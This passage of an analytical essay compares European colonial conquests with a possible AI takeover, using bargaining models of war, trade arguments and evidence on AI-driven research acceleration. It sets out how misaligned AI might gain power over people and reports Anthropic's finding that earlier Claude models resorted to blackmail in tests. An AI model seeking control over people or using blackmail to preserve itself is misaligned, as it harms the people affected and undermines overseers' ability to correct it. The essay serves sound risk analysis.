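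A request therefore sets a system to work but does not determine every step it takes. Cortés also sailed under instructions, and the governor who issued them later sent an army to arrest him. The 2026 evidence refutes the claim that AI systems do only what people ask. Whether any system would seek lasting control over people is still an open question.

### A gap in intelligence

Colonizers and Indigenous peoples differed in tools, institutions and knowledge, but they were equally intelligent. Māori could therefore master muskets and redesign their forts within a generation. An AI system that was much better than people at planning and invention might change its methods as fast as people adapted to them, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares expect of superintelligence.

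Goldstein limits his analysis to AI about as powerful as humans. He thinks models of bargaining and war stop applying when one side is vastly stronger, because that side loses almost nothing by fighting and so has little reason to negotiate. Colonial history is limited in a similar way, because it includes very wide gaps in weaponry, such as the one at Omdurman, but no gap in intelligence.

People could respond by using AI systems themselves, much as the Comanche built their power on European horses. But an AI adviser, unlike a horse, might share the aims of the systems it was supposed to guard against. This makes the AI case more dangerous, and how much more depends largely on whether people can build systems they have good reason to trust.

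### Disease, intermarriage and copying

AI systems cannot carry diseases such as smallpox, so contact with them would not cause accidental epidemics like those that killed so many people in the Americas. The steepest colonial population losses are therefore a poor guide to the harm AI would do by accident.

Goldstein notes that biological weapons may have no effect on AI systems, so a deliberately released pathogen could harm humans but not AIs. Smallpox was less one-sided, since in Mexico it also killed many of the Spaniards' allies.

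Humans and AI systems also could not have descendants in common, which closes a route by which many Taíno and Tasmanian Aboriginal families survived.

Copying gives AI a clearer advantage. Cortés had to wait for ships to replace his losses, and a settler's child took about fifteen years to grow up and work or fight. Anyone with enough chips can run another copy of a trained system almost at once. *AGI & War* describes a scenario in which a victorious state kills a defeated population and replaces it with copies of its own AI. Spanish employers in Mexico, by contrast, had to offer better pay and conditions when workers became scarce.

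Copies of an AI system still need chips, buildings and electricity, which take time to produce and are hard to hide. Hardware is therefore the nearest equivalent to the ships that limited colonial reinforcements. Large numbers of identical copies could easily act together, so Goldstein suggests building AI systems with varied designs.

### Learning from human writing

Cortés at first needed two interpreters to talk to the Mexica, one who translated between Spanish and Maya and another between Maya and Nahuatl. Today's AI systems learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so they start out with people's languages, laws and history, including detailed accounts of how earlier conquerors exploited divisions among their opponents.

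The same knowledge could make peace easier. Humans and AI could negotiate in a common language, without the kind of mistranslation that gave the English and Māori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi different meanings. Matthew Barnett, who criticised Kokotajlo's account of the conquests, expects AI systems to inherit human norms and legal traditions as well as language.

Learning from people does not by itself make AI safe or dangerous, because what a model learns depends on the text it is trained on. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced Claude's use of blackmail in earlier tests to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way. If its diagnosis is right, human writing can supply bad examples as well as shared norms, and developers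 have some power to correct the result.

### The dispute over trade

Colonisers who needed Indigenous labour had some reason to keep workers alive, although this did not save the Taíno. AI systems currently need people to make chips, maintain power stations and repair machines. Writers disagree about what would happen if that need disappeared.

Barnett argues that AI systems whose goals differ from ours would still usually do better by compromising than by fighting. They could earn money and buy what they wanted without taking people's property. A takeover attempt might fail, and each ally they recruited would increase the risk of exposure. They would also become obsolete as better systems appeared, so they might support laws that protect the weak from the strong. Barnett still puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 per cent, if AI transforms the economy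 this century.

His critics answer that Europeans in the Americas could also have grown rich peacefully. They could often buy large areas of land for a few manufactured goods, but many took land by force anyway. Negotiation was harder for them than it might be for AI, because the two sides shared no language or legal system. But the United States removed the Cherokee even after decades of dealing with them through treaties and courts.

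*AGI & War* explains why conquest might become more attractive. Most of what a modern country produces comes from its people, who are hard for an invader to control, so a war destroys much of what the winner wanted. If AI could do the same work more cheaply, human labour would lose most of its value and people would live off their property, which is much easier to steal than labour. The world would then be less like colonial Mexico and more like the Australian sheep frontier, where the newcomers wanted the land and did not need the people.

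#### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee survival

Defenders of trade often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can make 100 chips or do 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can make one chip or do four repairs.

The AI system gives up one chip for each repair it does, while the person gives up only a quarter of a chip. Both therefore gain if they trade one chip for every two repairs. The person does four repairs in an hour and receives two chips, twice what they could have made in that time. The AI system hands over two chips but can make four in the time those repairs would have taken it.

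But the person will not accept less than one chip for the hour's work, so the AI system can gain at most three chips from the exchange. Now suppose the land and energy supporting the person could produce ten chips an hour in some other use. If the system took them, it would gain ten chips an hour and lose the three from trade. It would be better off unless the theft caused other losses of more than seven chips an hour.

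The principle compares trade with no trade, and it assumes that both parties exist and keep what they own. It does not guarantee that the wage will buy enough food. In this example, a person who needed five chips an hour to live would starve, because no buyer would pay more than four.

#### The fate of horses

Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, uses horses to illustrate this. Demand for horses kept growing for decades after railways arrived, although some people in the nineteenth century predicted that railways would make horses obsolete. Railways enlarged the economy, and somebody still had to move goods to and from the stations. Demand stopped growing only when motor vehicles and farm machinery could do almost everything a horse could. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States then fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1970.

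Many people were fond of horses, but they had more profitable uses for the land that grew horse feed. Lowenstein concludes that AI systems with goals of their own would face similar incentives, and that neither trade nor competition between AI systems would be likely to protect people.

The example of horses shows that a long and productive partnership can end. It is less useful as a forecast, because horses never owned land, voted or controlled how tractors were designed. People start with all the property and political power, and would have to lose most of both before they were in the same position as horses.

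Even a peaceful compromise could leave people with too little. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8.2 billion people would occupy roughly 6.3 million square kilometres, or 4 per cent of the world's land. They would also need energy and raw materials. Even if this share of the world's resources were trivial to an AI system, the system might not leave it to people.

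### A bargain when power is shifting

Barnett's claim that fighting is wasteful is the starting point of the bargaining model of war, which Goldstein applies to humans and AI. Two sides want shares of a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a proportion *d* of the pot and the winner takes the rest. A side with a chance *p* of winning can therefore expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is then better for both than fighting.

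So the model has to explain why wars happen at all. Goldstein emphasises three causes:

- The sides may disagree about who would win.
- The balance of power may be changing, so that one side cannot trust the other to keep a deal.
- The sides may lack the shared conventions that usually limit a war, such as sparing civilians or stopping at a border.

He expects all three to be worse with AI. Nobody has fought such a war before, and a test score does not translate into a chance of victory. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a group that independently evaluates AI systems, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Conventions would also be hard to agree on, because AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

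#### A worked example

A change in the balance of power can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong each is. Suppose humans would win a war today with probability 0.8, but only 0.2 after AI improves. In this simpler version, fighting reduces each side's expected winnings by 0.1.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If they wait, the AI side will later be able to expect the same 0.7 from a war of its own, so it will not settle for less, and humans will get at most 0.3. The AI side may sincerely promise more today, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is stronger. Humans therefore do better by attacking at once, and an AI side that expects the attack has a reason to strike first.

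In general, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the human chances of winning now and later, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the human and AI costs of fighting. No deal will hold if

*p*₁ − *c*₁ > *p*₂ + *c*₂,

which is the same as

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c*₁ + *c*₂.

Bargaining fails when the declining side's expected loss of power is greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. In this example, the loss of power is 0.6 and the combined losses from fighting are 0.2.

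| Human chance now | Human chance later | Cost to each side | Human gain from fighting now | Most that humans can keep later | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |

The calculation leaves out anything humans might receive before the balance changes. Suppose the periods before and after the change are equally valuable, and the AI side gives humans everything in the earlier one. Humans would then receive at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. If they fought at the start, they would receive 0.7 in each period, or 1.4 in total, so even that concession would not quite be enough.

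The table suggests that a war could be prevented by limiting the change in power or by increasing the losses from fighting. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities, which would limit the change in power. He also recommends more trade between humans and AI, which would give both sides more to lose from a war. But a deal that holds could still be bad for humans. In the last row of the table, they might keep 0.55 or much less, depending on how well they bargained.

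The model also represents each side as a single decision-maker, although Mexico in 1519 was divided among many, as humanity is now. Moctezuma could not foresee how quickly the balance of power would turn against him, but people today have some warning that it may change. They might still fail to act together, and some might prefer to ally with the AI side.

### Who would enforce an agreement?

An outside authority can make a promise credible by punishing whoever breaks it. Some colonised peoples could appeal to one, at least in principle. Spanish courts helped communities in Oaxaca keep their land, but the Cherokee lost theirs despite winning in the US Supreme Court.

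Unlike some colonized peoples, humanity would have no distant parliament or public to petition after an AI takeover. This makes the AI case more dangerous, though perhaps not by much, since distant authorities often failed to restrain settlers. Other AI systems might check the strongest one if they wanted stable laws, as Barnett expects. They would be less like a court than like the rival empires that left Siam independent but still made it give up territory.

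Before a takeover, humans run the courts and governments. Goldstein suggests using that time to give AI systems property and contract rights, and perhaps a place in democratic institutions, so that they would have something to lose if the law collapsed. The proposal might make peace more attractive to them, but it would also let them gather wealth and influence legally. The East India Company's rise in Bengal shows how a trading partner can use revenue and legal rights to become a ruler.

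### How much time would people have?

Māori had about seventy years to adapt before the Treaty of Waitangi, and the Mapuche had decades of war in which to learn. People facing AI might have much less time, particularly if AI speeds up its own development.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on this. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. They tentatively attribute about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

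The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

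In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low. METR added that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of the pace of AI progress may be more significant than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment. Better models come from more computing power and better methods, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the methods. To double the overall pace, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important and only the researchers' work speeds up, it must speed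 up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the required speedup may now be about tenfold, because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that researchers' work and computing power matter equally. Cotra observes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this also requires the acceleration to keep compounding. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but that doesn't show that none exists.

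If the pace of progress doubled and then held steady, ten years of progress at the old rate would take five years. If the pace instead kept doubling, to twice the old rate in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, fourteen years of progress would take three. Laws, armies and schools seldom change that quickly, though people could use AI to speed up some of the work of changing them.

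Faster progress in AI research would not necessarily give AI systems power over people any faster, since a system would still need hardware, access and perhaps allies. Unlike any Māori chief, people today can also slow the newcomers down by building them more slowly. Companies may be reluctant to do this alone. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to withhold information that could accelerate other AI developers, which suggests that it takes its competitors seriously.
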